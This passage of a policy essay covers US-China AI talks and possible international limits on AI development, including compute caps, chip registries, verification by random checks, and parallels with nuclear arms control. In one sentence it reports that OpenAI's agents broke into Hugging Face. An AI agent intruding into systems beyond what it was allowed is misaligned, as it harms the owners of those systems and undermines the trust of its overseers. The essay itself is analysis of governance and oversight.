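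The channel is often compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The governments also have not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

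Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). In the Chinese account of the meeting (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but there is nothing about military decisions. In 2024, by contrast, both governments announced that Xi and President Biden had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

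Even under Bessent's version, an officer who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets an hour would count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Bessent had also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither his later remarks nor the Chinese account mentions any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting this year. They get on well, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that they were no closer to settling their dispute over advanced chips.

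### How China sees a slowdown

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, analysts argue that the leading companies want to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules, which newcomers would struggle to afford. The reporters add that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and that Anthropic had recently made deals for more than $180 billion of computing power. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst interviewed for the article, predicted that no company would really slow down.

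Ma was partly wrong, since Anthropic later delayed a training run. The complaint about national advantage is harder to answer. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead, keep restricting China's access to chips, and persuade China to accept limits as well. Chinese officials who don't expect to lose control of AI soon would be agreeing to stay behind the United States in return for protection from a danger they doubt.

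The kind of limit determines whether the leading country keeps its lead. Suppose American developers are four months ahead. If both countries work at half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but the American lead grows to eight months. If both instead stop at a fixed level of capability, China reaches it a little later and the gap disappears. An American government worried mainly about China should therefore prefer a limit on speed, while a Chinese government worried mainly about the United States should prefer a ceiling.

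China's proposals are mostly about access and representation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and a year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, considers it a weakness that the Chinese government has published no clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which leaves Washington to suggest many of the topics.

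The Chinese government wants a global institution for AI, while the American government wants bilateral talks. Stan quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who rejected "a globalist scheme of control", and at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Neither government seems to have proposed a cap on what its own companies may build.

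### Forms an agreement could take

The more an agreement restricts, the more each state has to know about what the other is doing.

| Agreement | What each state gives up | What the other has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Some secrecy about accidents | Very little |
| Common tests | Some secrecy about what its models can do | That the tested model is the one in use |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Speed | When companies train new models and start using them |
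| Cap on training compute | The largest models | Chips, data centres and training runs |
| Halt | Further progress towards superintelligence | All of the above, and research |

Incident reports are useful because an accident can look like an attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank in July instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might have blamed the US government. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But a government may not take the call. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A government may also keep quiet about an accident if reporting it would reveal a secret model.

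Common tests would give both governments the same evidence about danger, which they would need before agreeing on anything stricter. They can already test each other's open models, as American and British officials did with Kimi K3, but unreleased models are harder to test. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a more mundane obstacle is that in both countries the people who know how to test models are not usually the people with authority to make policy. No single American agency is in charge of testing models or negotiating about them.

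A limit on the rate of progress would be harder to check between states than within one. A company's most important use of a new model may be inside its own laboratory, so China would have to let foreign inspectors into Moonshot, and the United States would have to let them into OpenAI.

### Proposals for a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The statement is about a sentence long and contains no threshold for superintelligence, no means of enforcement, and no rule for deciding when scientists agree.

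Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, tried to fill in those details. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft agreement measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

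- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ for further training of an existing one.
- Runs above 10²² operations could go ahead only under monitoring.
- Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.
- Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to check.
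- Against a country that broke the rules or stayed outside them, members could use sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military attacks on its AI hardware.

This is far stricter than anything in Amodei's plan. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figures, 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models. The military clause resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that the states would agree beforehand on what justifies an attack, so a state would be less likely to provoke one by mistake. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

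### Counting chips and checking what they do

Inspectors can count the chips that developers use to train an AI system, but not the system's capabilities. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Inspectors would start with the chips. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each owner in an international registry and auditing a random sample. This system would miss smuggled chips, chips bought before the registry existed and chips made in undeclared factories. Even small gaps in the registry would matter. Suppose a country owns a million chips like the H100 and 2 per cent are missing from the registry. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those 20,000 chips can do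 about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is three times what it took to train GPT-4 and 60 times MIRI's limit.

States would next have to find each other's data centres. Each government would declare its own, and the others would check the list against satellite pictures, electricity use and equipment orders. A state could not hide the five-gigawatt cluster that Belfield expects by 2030, but it could easily hide 320 chips, which can do 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. With cooling, those chips would need roughly half a megawatt, about as much as a modest factory. A low cap is therefore much harder to check than a high one, and the MIRI researchers have to account for clusters that a looser treaty could ignore.

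Inspectors then have to find out what the registered chips are doing. Data centres could send them regular, anonymised usage reports. Belfield also describes a method in which inspectors send a mathematical puzzle to a random chip. If the answer comes back late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspectors learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, which protects trade and military secrets.

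Random checks can be effective. If a secret run occupies 2 per cent of a country's registered chips, the chance that 100 random checks all miss it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. With 200 checks it falls below 2 per cent. This assumes that one check can tell forbidden work from permitted work, which is becoming harder. In reinforcement learning, much of the training consists of generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors could ask for records of the work, repeat a random sample and compare the results, but they would learn more about what the company was doing.

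Visits to data centres would show whether anyone had tampered with the chips and whether the number on site matched the reports. But inspectors can only visit places they know about, so governments would depend on spies, intercepted messages and employees willing to talk to find undeclared sites. A secret project would need hundreds of scarce specialists, whose sudden disappearance from public life would be a clue. But intelligence can be wrong, and a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to publish the proof.

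A verification system must be likely to catch cheating while the other states still have time to respond, though it can miss some violations. If a hidden cluster can train a dangerous model in 90 days, annual inspections are nearly useless. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might itself help to monitor arms control, though each side would have to trust that AI.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

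Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Its data end in 2023, before AI did much of this research, so the pace may well be faster now.

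If the amount needed halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a training run at the cap is worth

2^(*t*/*h*)

times as much as it was at the start. The table shows how long a cap takes to lose its force.

| A run at the cap does as much as one that was originally | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
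| 100 times larger | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 1,000 times larger | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 using 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the computation needed to match it halves every eight months, four years would reduce that to about 3 × 10²³. By this estimate, MIRI's cap already permits a model as good as GPT-4.

Small clusters also become dangerous over time. At the start, 16 H100 chips would need about five years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. Five years later, they could train an equally good model in about ten days, and after ten years a single chip could do it in a day.

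The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem. In 1972 they froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. They set no limit on warheads, and both then fitted several to each missile.

Members of a treaty could lower the cap every year, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms were improving in places they couldn't see. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress even without those restrictions, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every 32 months instead of every 8, it would take almost 18 years for a training run at the cap to become a hundred times as effective. Belfield concedes that his own proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned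 to spread training over many sites.

### What happened with the atomic bomb

The first plan for controlling atomic energy relied less on inspection than most AI proposals do. In March 1946, American advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspectors could never keep up if each country ran its own nuclear plants, since the same plants could be used for peaceful or military purposes. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safe activities to individual countries. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant or open a secret mine, and either act would warn everyone else.

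Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an altered version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

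Each side wanted the other to go first. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had the only bombs, and Gromyko's would have had the United States disarm before it could check on anyone. Better drafting might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered a bomb. Still, the Soviet complaint is close to China's today, that the leading country wants to write the rules before it gives anything up.

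A less ambitious agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, eventually worked. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it now.

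The treaty had serious weaknesses. It came 24 years after Baruch's speech and did not stop the superpowers from building up their arsenals, which helped push the world total to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Countries without the bomb still resent that the treaty lets five others keep it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member and under inspection. Inspectors discovered how large it was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the agency then sought much stronger powers.

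Belfield would adapt this bargain to AI. Only countries whose rules satisfied an international agency could import the most advanced chips, and members would share the benefits of the technology. This might persuade countries that can't make such chips, but China is building its own and would probably see the offer as another form of American export controls. In the more likely version, the United States and China would keep their frontier models and jointly stop others from building them, which would repeat the old treaty's unfairness.

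AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, most of which make it harder to control. A bomb always needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, while the computing power needed for a given model keeps falling. A thief can make a thousand copies of a stolen model's weights, which is impossible with a stolen bomb. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test on the other side of the world, but nothing comparable would detect a successful training run. There is also less time. Belfield says institutions like these may take years or decades to build, and Amodei fears a catastrophe within one year.

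A government that cheats on an AI treaty might lose control of what it builds, whereas one that cheated on a nuclear treaty got a weapon it could control. This difference favours agreement, because it gives governments a selfish reason to comply even if nobody is watching. The more seriously leaders take misalignment, the stronger that reason is. Similarly, in the game between two states, a high enough risk of catastrophe makes restraint the better choice for both.

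### Could enforcement become oppressive?

Kratsios was partly defending American freedom of action, but global enforcement also faces a more general objection. Inspectors could begin with a few enormous data centres, but if algorithms keep improving, they will have to watch clusters of 16 chips and later single machines. That would bring enforcement closer to the surveillance Bostrom imagined for a world where weapons are easy to make.

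A ban on research is more intrusive still, because officials would have to decide which ideas people may pursue. The United States did something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. But few people need to know how to build a bomb, whereas a more efficient way to train a neural network is useful to hospitals, banks and universities.

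The enforcers may also be untrustworthy. A registry of every powerful computer would help a government that wanted to shut down its critics' servers. Two powers that enforced a halt on everyone else could reserve the best models for themselves, or call a competitor's data centre dangerous and destroy it. They could also make an honest mistake with terrible results. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles.

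Supporters of a treaty can reply that nuclear inspectors visit plants without following citizens around. A government would learn little about a chip's owner from a check that reveals only whether the chip is busy. A treaty could require that several states approve any use of force and that the evidence be published afterwards. It could also lapse after a few years unless the members renewed it.

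These protections suit an agreement that covers large data centres for a short time. They would be much harder to maintain through decades of policing small clusters and private research. Scher and colleagues accept that burden because they fear human extinction. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that a world authority might never give up its powers, could reasonably reject the longer regime and still support a few years of inspections at the largest sites.
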